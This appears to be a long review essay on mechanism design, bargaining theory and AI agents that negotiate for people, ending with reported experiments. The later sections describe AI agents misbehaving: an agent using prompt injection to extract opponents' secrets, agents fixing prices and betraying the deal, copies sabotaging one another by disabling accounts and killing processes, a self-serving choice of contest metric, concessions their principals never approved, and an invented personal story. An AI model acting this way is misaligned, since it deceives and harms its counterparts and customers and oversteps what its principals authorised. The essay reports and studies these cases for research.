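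Careful agents can reach the harmful outcome even without any change in their instructions. An agent that weighs the consequences of its own choice will accept the job if it expects a rival to take it otherwise, because declining would lose its principal 30 and help nobody. When all five agents reason this way, each is right that a rival would accept, and the lorries run at night even though every agent gives the third resident full weight.

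An agent that refuses harmful work whatever its rivals do would avoid this trap, but would lose contracts to less scrupulous agents. A common rule for all carriers, for instance as a licence condition, would remove that disadvantage. But the city would then have to verify how each agent treats outsiders, which a principal may be able to change with a single private instruction. A later test in which AI agents exchange books gives some evidence of how much cooperative instructions change their behaviour.

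## Could AI agents remove the obstacles that defeat human bargaining?

A resident who loses $40 a night to lorries rarely negotiates with the lorries' owner, because finding the right person, hiring a lawyer and enforcing the contract would cost more than she could gain. Economists call these expenses transaction costs. Coase's account of bargaining between neighbours assumes they are zero, and software agents could bring them fairly close to zero.

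### The optimistic case

In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier imagines that everybody has a personal agent that learns their preferences over many conversations. It might learn that its principal tolerates loud music on a Saturday but not on a Sunday. The agent for a household with an asthmatic child broadcasts a high price for letting diesel lorries into the street, and a lorry's agent works out whether to pay this "clean air fee" or take a detour. If a neighbour in labour has to reach the hospital, the other agents drop their prices to zero or below, because their principals want her to get there. Krier, who leads a policy team at Google DeepMind but writes in a personal capacity, dislikes outright bans because they treat trivial and intolerable harms alike.

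Today, a polluter can often ignore ten thousand residents because organising them costs too much. Krier imagines their AI agents forming a coalition almost instantly and naming a collective price for accepting a factory's emissions. A developer who wants to build something ugly would likewise have to find a price that every homeowner would accept. Communities could still settle some questions by equal votes instead of money.

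Krier acknowledges several limits. Somebody has to decide whether people start with a right to make noise or a right to quiet, which he calls a constitutional choice. A poor farmer may sell a right cheaply because he needs the cash, and people often demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. Governments may have to pay for poor people's agents, as they pay for public defenders. If a haulier refuses to pay the clean air fee, a court has to enforce it. And nobody can bargain with a person who wants to release a deadly pathogen, so the state has to prohibit such acts.

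The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to make it easier to learn prices, negotiate terms, write contracts and check compliance. An agent's time is worth little, so it could begin haggling over a summer rental a year and a half ahead. But agents also create problems for one another. Applying for jobs has become so easy that many firms receive several times as many applications as before, which makes it harder to pick the right person. Agents that browse the web burden websites with traffic, and Cloudflare, which manages website traffic, now lets site owners charge automated visitors, much like a small Pigouvian tax. Shahidi and colleagues write that whether agents increase welfare overall is "an empirical question".

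They also expect agents to make some neglected mechanisms practical. For example, deferred acceptance, a method of matching workers with jobs, gives the side that proposes no reason to lie, but it needs long rankings that few people would bother to write. In work by Gili Rusak and colleagues, people on an online platform described in their own words the tasks they liked. A language model used these descriptions to rank many tasks, and its rankings were more accurate than people's own rankings of fewer tasks.

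Such an agent could fill in the 60 million valuations that a carrier might need for an auction of ten loading slots. But it would have to guess wherever its principal had never stated a preference. Shahidi and colleagues expect this problem to persist even as models get better at interpreting what people do say.

### Two different obstacles

The theorems of Myerson and Satterthwaite and of Mailath and Postlewaite assume that talking and contracting are free. Bargaining fails in their models because a party can gain by misstating what the deal is worth to it, and an AI agent that negotiates faster has the same incentive.

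In the uniform example, the operator's gain and the resident's loss are each equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $100. Perfect decisions would be worth $16.67 on average, and the best voluntary negotiation yields $14.06. If lawyers cost $20 per negotiation, negotiating costs more on average than it yields. Agents that did the job for a few cents would recover nearly all of the $14.06, leaving $2.61 lost to private information. Krier's optimism may therefore be largely justified for two parties. It is much less justified for the street of a hundred households, where even free negotiation could allow night deliveries only 0.3% of the time, although they were almost always worthwhile.

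Current agents can misstate their figures and miss good deals just as people do. In a conversation from *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), a seller's agent that could accept $1.29 called $1.95 a "fair price". In a conversation from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a buyer's agent offered 26 for an item that had cost the seller 22.40, but the two sides reached no deal.

Low transaction costs can even destroy information. A reader of Krier's essay objected that some frictions are useful because people who overcome them show how much they care. If objecting to night deliveries means spending an evening at a public hearing, an official can infer that those who come mind the noise a lot. If agents can object without any effort from the people they represent, even people who only slightly dislike lorries will object, and the official will learn little about the harm from the number of objections. Shahidi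 and colleagues expect online platforms to restore some friction deliberately, for instance by charging for posts.

### The residents' club

Krier recognises that a homeowner might hold out for an absurd price. To prevent this, he proposes a voluntary bargaining club. Each member privately enters the minimum they would accept, and software combines these figures into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. If the deal goes through, every member receives a "common clearing price". Krier argues that members therefore gain nothing by overstating their minimum and only risk losing the deal.

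His argument depends on how the software sets the price, which he doesn't specify. If every member has to be willing, the common price must be at least the highest minimum, so a member can gain by overstating her minimum, but only if her report sets the price. The two residents would lose 40 and 35 from night deliveries worth 90 to the firms. If both report honestly, the price is 40 each and the firms pay 80. If the first resident reports 44 instead, the firms pay 88 and she is 4 better off.

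She may not know that hers is the highest minimum, but this makes no difference. Suppose she thinks the most that the firms would pay per household is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If another member's report is higher than hers, hers has no effect. If her report r is the highest, she expects to gain

(r − 40)(100 − r)/100,

which is largest at r = 70. Whatever the others report, she can do no better than to report 70, the price that a lone seller would ask. A resident who would lose h reports (100 + h)/2.

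The club could avoid this by letting the firms name the sum. If they offer 90, each member gets 45, and the club accepts only if nobody's minimum is above 45. Honesty is a dominant strategy because no report can change what a member is paid if the deal goes through. But if the members would lose 60 and 15, the first refuses her 45 and the deal fails, although their losses total only 75. An unequal split, such as 67 and 23, would satisfy both. The club would have to know who loses more to choose that split, and members who are paid according to their reported losses have a reason to exaggerate.

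Letting a majority decide would remove the individual veto, but a majority can approve deals that do more harm than good. Suppose three residents would lose 10, 10 and 100, and the firms offer each of them 30. The two who would lose 10 vote yes, and the deal passes even though the residents lose 120 in total and the firms gain at most about 90.

Instant coalitions face the same difficulty on a larger scale. Ten thousand agents can find one another in a moment, but the coalition knows its members' losses only from their reports. Suppose it learns that the factory would cost them $40 million in total, and believes the factory's gain is anywhere between 0 and $100 million. By the same calculation as before, its most profitable "non-negotiable" price is $70 million, which blocks half of the worthwhile deals. Coalitions would help residents get paid, which may be reason enough to want them, but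 more bargaining power doesn't by itself lead to better decisions.

### A tax on declared values

Krier suggests that people who persistently name inflated prices should lose voting weight or pay a fee modelled on a Harberger tax. The fee would be a percentage of the price they claim, charged periodically. A homeowner who says she would accept a building only for $10 million would regularly pay a percentage of $10 million.

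In the uniform example, now on its original scale from 0 to 1, suppose the resident declares a price p at which the operator may go ahead. She owes tax at rate τ on p whether or not it does. With a loss of h, she expects

(p − h)(1 − p) − τp,

which is largest at p = (1 + h − τ)/2. She declares her true loss only if τ equals 1 − h, the chance that the operator would pay that much. The right rate therefore depends on the very figure that the official doesn't know. At a rate of 50%, a resident who loses 0.5 is honest, one who loses 0.2 declares 0.35, and one who loses 0.9 declares only 0.7.

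The tax still makes the errors smaller. The average total gain rises from 1/8 without the tax to 5/32 at a 50% rate, if the revenue goes to somebody who values it fully. A gain of 5/32 is 94% of the efficient gain, compared with 84% under the best voluntary mechanism.

The improvement is possible because the arrangement is no longer voluntary. A resident who had a right to quiet nights now has to pay for them, and the tax takes most from those who need quiet most. Even if the city returns the average tax as a fixed sum, a resident with a loss of 1 ends up 0.19 worse off on average than with undisturbed nights, while one who doesn't mind the noise ends up 0.31 better off. The tax therefore works rather like sharing the right between the two sides.

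Krier's other safeguard would make any coalition that vetoes a project compensate everyone who loses from the veto, such as people who would have rented the new flats. The residents would then pay the firms 90 to keep the lorries away at night. This resembles the VCG charges, and it gives the residents the right incentive if the firms would really lose 90. But if the firms report their own loss and receive the payment, they have an incentive to exaggerate the loss.

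### Proving what a deal is worth

All these schemes let a party claim any figure, and the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem assumes that it can. If parties could report only their true figures, the mechanism wouldn't have to pay them to be honest. In the uniform example, the two sides would reveal g and h, go ahead whenever g was larger, and set the price halfway between the two. The result would be efficient, voluntary and balanced.

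DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, prove a general version of this. Each player submits a program that determines, based on the other players' programs, whether to disclose the player's type and what action to take. The program can withhold the type but can't misreport it. If all the programs are of the agreed kind, they disclose their players' types to one another and carry out the agreed plan. If one player submits a different kind of program, the other programs withhold their players' types from that player and take the actions that hurt that player most.

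Every feasible outcome that gives each player at least this punishment payoff is then an equilibrium, including the efficient ones. The players don't need a mediator, and because nobody can misreport a type, the outcome doesn't have to be incentive compatible. However, the guarantee is weaker than individual rationality as defined earlier. If the others can harm a player more than they would by walking away, the theorem also covers deals that leave that player worse off than no agreement.

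Agents that can prove private facts will often disclose them. If carriers can certify their noise levels, the one with the quietest lorries will do so, then the next quietest, until everyone assumes that any carrier without a certificate has loud lorries. Economists call this unravelling. It can fail when a proof also reveals information that the other side could exploit. In an example that DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt, a country could avoid a war by letting inspectors confirm that its army is strong, but the inspectors would also learn where it is vulnerable to a sneak attack. It therefore keeps them out, its neighbour offers too little territory, and the two fight. A program acting for the country could admit the inspectors only if the neighbour's program was bound not to exploit what they found. Similarly, a carrier's accounts could prove its gain of 30, but they would also show the warehouse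 who the carrier's other customers are.

The simplest such program cooperates only with an exact copy of itself. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) calls these early constructions brittle. DiGiovanni and Clifton's version simulates the other programs and cooperates if they do. To keep the programs from simulating one another forever, it cooperates unconditionally with a small probability ε. A cheat can exploit this, but gains at most

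(1 − ε)⁻² − 1

times the highest payoff in the game, which is about 2% when ε is 1%.

The practical obstacles are considerable. A counterpart has to be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run, and reading the code may expose private information before any deal is agreed. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) argues that revealing source code may be impractical. DiGiovanni and Clifton themselves wrote in 2023 that neither human institutions nor AI systems had the transparency their theorem requires. They suggest that agents place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies can inspect one another but can disclose only what each agent's program allows.

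### What no record can prove

A carrier's contracts, wage bills and fuel receipts provide evidence of its gain from night work, but there is little evidence of a resident's loss of 40. A sensor can record that she woke up three times, but not what payment would make up for it. Her agent can prove that its file contains the number 40, but not that the number is accurate, because she supplied it. If reporting 74 would get her a better deal, she can tell her agent 74, and even an honest agent will then disclose the false number.

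The revelation principle covers this arrangement too. Her instruction to the agent is her report, and the agents and their proofs are part of the mechanism. If nothing checks the instruction, the Myerson-Satterthwaite theorem still applies.

An agent that learned her preferences by watching her for months would be harder to mislead. But if she knew that it would later prove what it had learned, she would have a reason to complain loudly about every lorry, or to choose an agent whose conclusions suited her better. Krier expects competition among providers to produce loyal advocates. But it is not obvious that a loyal advocate would keep a record that let the other side verify the least its client would accept.

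Partial proof can be enough to set a price. If records establish that a resident's loss is between 0.3 and 0.4 and the operator's gain is between 0.5 and 0.7, a price of 0.45 leaves both better off, whatever the exact figures are.

Verification looks most promising when only the operator knows the harm. Jehiel and Moldovanu's impossibility result applies when the official has only the operator's word, but a test can certify an engine's noise, though not a resident's annoyance. Suppose the official charges an operator the harm it proves, or the maximum of 1 if it proves nothing. Then an operator with a harm below 1 gains by proving it, and the activity goes ahead exactly when g exceeds h. The average total gain rises from 1/8 to 1/6, without large bets or shared beliefs. However, a small carrier that can't afford the test would pay too much, and nobody can disclose a harm that no one in the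 negotiation knows about.

### Sealed computers and hidden rules

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, and a buyer who has heard the description may no longer need to pay. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI Agreements*, propose to solve this with a trusted execution environment, which is hardware designed to keep a computation secret from outsiders. The inventor's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent inside the hardware, which releases the invention and the payment if both agents accept a price and deletes the session if either refuses. *Conditional Recall* (2025) models a similar solution, in which a buyer of secrets can take a pill that makes him forget them if he decides not to buy.

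Suppose an invention is worth 80 with the buyer's investment, and the inventor could earn 40% of that alone. Without the hardware, the inventor says nothing and gets 32. Inside it, the agents split the extra 48 equally, so the inventor gets 56 and the buyer 24. The arrangement is safe only up to a limit, because the companies that run the hardware might collude to steal the idea. If k of them have to collude, and each risks a penalty C and gives itself away with probability p, a secret is safe up to a value of

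kC(1 − (1 − p)ᵏ)/(1 − p)ᵏ.

With three companies, a 20% risk for each and a penalty of $1 million, the limit is about $2.9 million. Stephenson and colleagues also allow for agents that make mistakes, and find that capping the buyer's budget and setting a minimum price for the seller preserve most of the gains. In *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026), language models play the seller in such a sealed negotiation and decide how much to reveal.

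Sealed hardware makes disclosure reversible. This works for inventions because the buyer's agent can inspect them. A valuation can't be inspected in the same way, so the hardware only keeps the reported figure secret. In Myerson's sale with a split price, the seller who values the object at $0 would still profit by reporting $80. Sealing does help people who will meet again, since the firms can't use tonight's report of 40 to drive a harder bargain tomorrow. But it could hurt outsiders. If two firms' agents agree on night deliveries inside sealed hardware, the neighbours may never find out what the firms knew about the noise.

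Cryptography can also hide the rules of a mechanism. Normally, a designer who wants others to trust a mechanism has to publish it, which may reveal the designer's costs or aims. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) avoids this with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The designer commits to a hidden rule and proves that it has the promised incentive properties. After the parties report their preferences, the designer proves that the outcome follows from the rule. A warehouse could use this to choose among carriers without revealing its costs, and the carriers could check that it didn't change the rule after seeing their bids.

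This removes the need for a public rule or a trusted mediator. But the impossibility theorems already assume that the designer can commit perfectly, so where they show that no rule can be efficient, truthful, voluntary and self-financing, neither better commitment nor a proof about the rule can provide one.

### Promises in small steps

Even parties who know each other's payoffs can fail to cooperate, and binding promises may help. Two programs might each promise to pay the other for cooperating, which makes cooperation worthwhile for both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld study the case where only one player, the leader, makes such promises, including in games with private information. They find that computing the best promises is NP-hard in some cases.

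Matthew Jackson and Simon Wilkie showed that promises can also backfire when several parties make them. Suppose two lorries meet in a narrow street. If only the first gives way, it gets 1 and the second gets 2. If only the second gives way, the first gets 2 and the second gets 0. If both give way, both get 0, and if neither does, both lose 10. The total is highest, at 3, when only the first gives way. But the first lorry's agent can promise to pay the second 20 if that happens. The first will then certainly drive on to avoid paying, so the second gives way. The first gets 2 without paying the 20, and the total falls to 2.

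In *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments*, Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) prevent such manoeuvres by capping the promises. In each round, every player may add a small binding promise that depends on the outcome. The players then vote on whether to hold another round. Unless they all agree, they play the game with the promises made so far.

For example, two firms each choose between an old and a new schedule. If both keep the old one, each gets 0. If both switch, the first gains 10 and the second loses 3. If only one switches, each loses 2. Without promises, both keep the old schedule, although switching together would gain them 7 in total. In each of six rounds, the first firm promises to pay the second another 1 if both switch, which leaves the first with 4 and the second with 3. If either firm departs from this plan, the other ends the rounds and both keep the old schedule.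 This threat remains credible because a single promise of 1 is too small to give either firm a reason to switch when the other keeps the old schedule.

Geffner and colleagues prove that this works for any finite game with a non-degenerate equilibrium to start from, which roughly means one that survives slight changes in the payoffs. Most equilibria meet this condition. With a small enough cap, the players can reach the largest possible total payoff and divide it in any way that makes each of them better off than in the starting equilibrium.

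The theorem shows that a good outcome is an equilibrium, but it doesn't show that the players will find it. Geffner and colleagues suggest a default, such as an equal split. The number of rounds grows as the cap shrinks, and the proof gives no practical estimate of how small the cap has to be. The total includes only the players' own payoffs, so two firms could use the protocol to agree more easily on a schedule that keeps their neighbours awake. Every player also has to know all the payoffs to work out which promises are needed and whether the threat still holds. Geffner and colleagues leave open whether a similar result is possible when payoffs are private, but expect it would need a different approach.

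## How do AI agents behave when they negotiate or bid?

The theorems so far describe players who work out which strategy serves them best and then follow it. A language-model agent may do neither. It might bid honestly by default, concede because its training rewarded agreeableness, or misunderstand what its principal wants. Several experiments published in 2026 measured how such agents behave.

### Bidding when honesty is the best strategy

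In a sealed-bid VCG auction of one object, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so no bidder can gain from a false bid. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, ran 30 such auctions with each of two fairly small language models from Meta. Each auction had three agents with true values such as 40, 65 and 90, and each agent knew only its own value. With both models, the agent with the highest true value won every auction. With Llama 4 Scout, the winner bid its true value of 90 in all 30 auctions. With Llama 3.1 8B, the winner bid its true value only once, and the winning bids ranged from 75 to 100 and were on average 0.93 too low.

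These errors did no damage, because any bid from 75 to 100 beats a rival's 65 and leads to the same payment. An official who checked only who won would therefore have rated both models as perfect. The errors would matter against rivals whose bids were closer to the agent's own value of 90. If another agent bid 80, an agent that bid 75 would miss a gain of 10. If another bid 95, an agent that bid 100 would pay 95 for something worth 90 to it.

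Llama 4 Scout's honest bidding is encouraging but hard to interpret. The model may have understood that a false bid can't help, or it may have repeated the number in its instructions. A first-price auction, in which winners pay their own bids, could separate these explanations, because an agent that bids its full value there never makes a profit. Albayaydh and Zhao did not run one, and they leave the reason for the model's honesty open. They also found that such measurements are easily distorted. Their first analysis made the model look less honest than it was, because the software took the first number in each reply as the bid, and the model had numbered the steps of its reasoning.

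The two models did worse when they had to find a good deal by talking. In a second task, two agents divided 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good at 2 a unit and the second at 1, and the other had the opposite values. The best division gives each agent all of the good it prefers, for a total value of 400, while splitting both goods evenly yields 300, or 75% of the maximum. When the agents chatted freely, their deals reached 75% with the smaller model and 76% with the larger one, about the same as an even split. With fixed formats for offers and replies, the larger model reached 84% and the smaller one 76%. Adding software that rejected rule-breaking messages made the results more consistent but hardly changed the averages.

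Albayaydh and Zhao suggest, but did not test, that training models to be agreeable may lead them to settle for whatever sounds fair. In a third task, three agents had to agree unanimously on who would do which of five jobs, and they succeeded in one of 24 attempts. This is weak evidence about unanimity in general, because the agents had only six rounds and the setup had flaws that Albayaydh and Zhao acknowledge.

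### Trading with private values

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares how people, language models and purpose-built programs play the same game. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has a private value between $0.10 and $1.00 for a chip of any other colour. If a blue chip is worth $0.20 to one player and $0.90 to another, both gain when the first gives the second a blue chip for a green one. The players take turns proposing trades, nine in all, and the other two privately accept or refuse each one. If both accept, one of them is picked at random to make the trade.

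The researchers recruited 216 people, who played in groups of three for real money. They then replayed the same starting positions with groups of agents based on GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro, both from 2024, and with groups of Bayesian agents. A Bayesian agent considers the values the other players might have, rules out those that conflict with what they accept or refuse, and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself.

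In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the largest possible total gain and the better language-model agents achieved 62%. The Bayesian agents achieved between 74% and 80%, depending on the number of colours. The largest possible gain is what a planner who knew every value could achieve without making anybody worse off, so private information may make part of the remaining 20% unattainable, though Qian and colleagues did not calculate how much. The language models could in principle have matched the Bayesian agents, which had the same information. However, the Bayesian agents benefited from assuming that the others would accept any trade with an immediate gain, which was true in groups made up of copies of themselves.

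People and GPT-4o achieved similar total gains in different ways. GPT-4o made cautious proposals that left the other players a generous share, and those players usually accepted. People proposed trades that looked fair, but were refused more often. The Bayesian agents' proposals strongly favoured the proposer and often failed, but a refusal lost them only one turn and revealed something about the other players' values. Since every group contained only one kind of player, we can't tell from this experiment how a generous agent would fare against a greedy one. A principal whose agent concedes too much could lose a lot in such a pairing, even if the total gain stayed the same.

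### Players who don't delegate

In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) used the chip game to study what happens when people can let an agent play for them. They recruited 324 people and analysed the 243 whose groups of three finished all three games. Each game offered a different kind of help from Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Advisor recommended moves, a Coach commented on moves the player had drafted, and a Delegate made the move itself, which the player could not veto. Players decided at every turn whether to use the help.

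In the earlier experiment, groups of people without AI achieved 54% of the maximum gain on this study's measure. Groups with access to the Delegate achieved 62%, while the Advisor and the Coach made almost no difference. The Delegate's improvement is statistically significant on its own (p = 0.03) but not after a correction for testing three kinds of help at once (p = 0.10), so the benefit is plausible but not established.

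Players who had access to the Delegate but never used it for a proposal also seemed to benefit. On average, each gained 21.8% of the group's maximum, compared with 17.9% for players in all-human groups and 20.1% for those who used the Delegate. The evidence for this spillover is weaker still (p = 0.16 after correction), although the abstract presents it as a fact. These players also chose not to delegate, so they may already have differed from the others.

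If the benefit is real, it probably comes from the Delegate's offers. The Delegate proposed larger and less even trades than people did, and the players who accepted them gained more. The Advisor could suggest similar trades, but players sent its suggestions unchanged only 71% of the time. The players who didn't delegate therefore gained as partners in better trades, so their gains are not evidence of how trades affect people who have no part in them. Although the Delegate did best, only 47 players said they would choose it in future, compared with 107 for the Advisor.

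### Choosing which agent to send

Principals also choose which model represents them, and when they choose separately, both can end up with less than they could have had. Madmon and Tennenholtz propose in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare* that a mediator should influence this choice instead of the bargaining that follows. They used existing data on 13 models that bargained in pairs by alternating offers, and treated each pair's average payoffs as the payoffs in a game between the principals. If each principal picks the best reply to the other's model, the first sends Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the second sends Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a total payoff of about 0.073.

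A platform that allowed only Google's Gemini models would raise this total by 11% if it also banned the outdated Gemini 1.5 Flash. If that model stayed available, both principals might settle on it and end up with a lower total than without any restriction. The platform could instead recommend a pair of models and give the principals vouchers if both follow its advice. This would raise the total by 30%, but the scheme isn't budget balanced because the platform would have to pay for the vouchers, which would cost 10% of the original total.

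These figures are calculated, and no actual principals chose among the models. Newer models have since replaced those in the data, so the particular pairs matter less than the finding that separate choices can go wrong. The total counts only the two principals' payoffs, so a platform could raise it by steering principals towards agents that agree more readily on deals that harm their neighbours. Madmon and Tennenholtz accept that mediation can affect outsiders and suggest adding them to the game as players, but this requires someone to know what the outsiders stand to lose.

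### A stronger agent on one side

Researchers assigned the values in all these games, but Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real people and their belongings. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees in San Francisco about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each had $100 to spend, and Claude agents then traded on their behalf without consulting them again. In the version whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

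Anthropic also ran three other versions for comparison. In two of the four versions, each employee had an even chance of getting an agent that ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its strongest. Among the 161 items that sold in at least two versions, an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, the same buyer paid $38 for a broken bicycle when a Haiku agent was selling it and $65 when an Opus agent was.

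A higher price moves money from the buyer to the seller, which doesn't by itself reduce efficiency. People with Opus agents also completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku agents. These deals may have created value that Haiku agents would have missed, or Opus agents may have taken them from others in the same market. We can't distinguish these explanations by comparing the two groups.

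The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 means a deal favoured neither side, people rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Competition among providers can't produce the loyal advocates Krier expects if customers don't recognise a poor one.

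The employees' instructions mattered less than the model. Those who asked for aggressive bargaining were not significantly more likely to sell their items, and did not pay significantly less for what they bought. Their items sold for about $6 more, but almost all of this difference was explained by their having told Claude to ask for about $26 more. The price a seller stated in the interview therefore mattered more than the agent's tone. That price served as a report to a mechanism, and sellers had no incentive in this market to state their true minimum.

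### What agents don't know about their principals

One agent in the first market judged its principal's taste correctly but didn't know what he already owned, so it bought him the same snowboard he already had. Another agent, while arranging for someone to spend a day with a colleague's dog, made up a story about having just moved house. An agent that invents details of its principal's life might also invent how much the principal values something.

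Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) measured how well agents understood what people wanted. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for another book. Each employee also ranked ten books, and the agents' rankings agreed with the employees' on 61% of pairs, compared with 50% by guessing. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short conversation. It found that the agents traded well, and that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented.

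No payment rule corrects an agent's mistaken belief about its principal's preferences. An agent that believes its principal's loss is 30 when it is 40 will report 30 under VCG, and that report is honest by the theory's standards. Longer conversations with the principal would probably help, but they would use up some of the time that agents are supposed to save.

The book exchange also tested whether agents behave differently when told to consider other people. According to Clubic, a French technology news site, 201 employees took part. Half of the agents were told to be ruthless, and the other half also had to make sure that everyone went home with a book. The second group accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. Their principals lost little by this, since the ruthless agents scored only 0.02 points higher. By comparison, agents running on Opus scored 0.12 points higher than those running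 on Haiku. However, the scores used Claude's estimate of each person's ranking, so they measure how well the agents did by their own understanding of what people wanted.

This is modest support for building agents that give some weight to other people's welfare. The instruction changed what the agents accepted and left their principals only slightly worse off. But everyone who might have ended up without a book had an agent trading for them, so the test didn't cover whether agents would show concern for people who have no agent.

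### Secrets that an opponent can extract

Clubic also describes a competition at MIT in which agents negotiated agreements such as job contracts and leases. Michelle Vaccaro, now at Harvard Business School, analysed more than 180,000 of these negotiations. One of the most effective agents used prompt injection, hiding instructions in its messages that led its opponents to reveal private information.

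Such attacks go beyond ordinary bluffing. In the theory, each party chooses its own strategy and reveals its type only if that strategy calls for it. An agent that follows instructions hidden in an opponent's message lets the opponent choose part of its strategy. The standard results then no longer predict the outcome, and a principal may end up worse off than if its agent had refused to deal. A mechanism that accepts only a number from each party and passes no messages between them leaves much less room for this attack. But the agents would also lose whatever they might have achieved by talking, such as discovering an alternative that nobody had listed.

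### Agents that fix prices

VCG assumes that each party chooses its report independently. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a pricing game in which agents coordinated instead. Three to eight agents competed as sellers, each trying to maximise its own profit and facing the same wholesale cost of 10. In a one-round game, the sellers should undercut one another until the price is close to cost. Over several rounds, they can earn more by keeping prices high together.

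When the agents had a private channel, one argued in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin", and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents still matched one another's prices to the penny by watching a public list of offers. Anthropic doesn't say which model the agents used or how many times it ran the game, so the result shows that agents can collude but not how often they do.

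Models from different companies can coordinate too. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes a test by the AI safety company Andon Labs in which Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines for a simulated year. The models could email one another under pseudonyms and began to coordinate prices. GPT-5.6 Sol suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

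This kind of betrayal limits price-fixing, because each seller can gain by undercutting the others. But under VCG, once both residents exaggerate enough, neither gains by returning to the truth. Agents that break a price agreement within weeks might therefore continue to exaggerate together under VCG indefinitely.

Banning private messages may not prevent this. Suppose the official repeats the VCG decision every night and keeps all reports secret. A resident's agent still learns whether the lorries ran and how much its principal owes. If the first resident's agent keeps reporting 100, her charge falls from 55 to nothing on any night when the other agent also reports 100. Two agents that experiment with their reports could discover this from their bills alone, much as the sellers coordinated through the public list.

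### When the agents are copies

Agents can also act alike without meaning to coordinate. In a software project that Anthropic describes, 30 agents running on the same model started work at the same time, and 18 chose the same name for their branch of the code. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player is tempted to exploit the others' cooperation, all the agents adopted the same strategy and stopped cooperating at the same moment. Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, because they will have different information and run on different models, but still less than people would.

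Errors do more harm when agents share them. Suppose two residents would lose $40 and $35 from a deal that gains the firms $90. Each resident's agent misjudges the loss by $10, too high as often as too low. The mechanism wrongly rejects the deal only if both estimates are too high, which brings the reported losses to $95. This happens one time in four if the errors are independent, but half the time if both agents are copies of one model and always make the same error. Limiting each household to one report would stop people from registering false names, but it wouldn't help here, because both households are real.

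Mechanisms that compare reports would be harmed more. Peer prediction relies on two witnesses' reports matching because both heard the same lorries. Two copies of a model might give matching reports because they tend to answer alike, and the official would learn little from their agreement. Bets that use one party's information to test another's have the same weakness if a single model interprets the evidence for both.

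### Agreeing on the rules

Agents may also have to settle a conflict when nobody has given them a mechanism. Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work, for instance by disabling accounts and running scripts to shut down processes. Anthropic ran 120 such episodes with each model. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or stayed unresolved, while 98% of those with Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

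In several of the Mythos 5 episodes, the agents devised their own mechanism, a contest to see which language the program performed best in. The Rust agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and in one record of its reasoning, an agent warned against being seen as "metric shopping". The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned what their own users had asked for.

The contest was much better than sabotage, but it differed from mechanism design theory in two ways. The theory usually assumes a designer with no stake in the outcome, whereas here an agent shaped the rules to suit itself. The losing agents also made a concession that their principals had not approved. A truce between agents is voluntary for their principals only if the agents have the authority to make the concessions.

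### Harm to people outside the deal

Most of these experiments involved deals that couldn't harm outsiders, such as auctions for an object of no concern to the losers, trades of coloured chips or a swap of two novels. The reported gains cover only the participants, so they can't show whether better negotiators would complete more deals that harm outsiders, such as the night deliveries that affect the third resident around the corner. The pricing game is an exception because customers pay the higher prices, but Anthropic doesn't report how much they would lose.

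A test with a shared computer system came closer to measuring an externality. Agents had to get jobs through the system, which had limited capacity, and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automatic requests, as often as 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted only 117 jobs. Each request used capacity that other agents needed, and its sender paid nothing for it. But the harm fell on agents competing for the same system, so even this test didn't measure harm to people who had no agent.

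Another of Anthropic's experiments bears on whether agents would bring up a harm that only one of them knows about. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, while facts known only to individual agents showed that the other was better. The agents had no conflict of interest, so none had a reason to hide anything. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent that had all the facts almost always chose correctly. An agent that has noticed the house behind the loading bay may therefore fail to get the others to take it into account, even when its principal would not benefit from hiding it.

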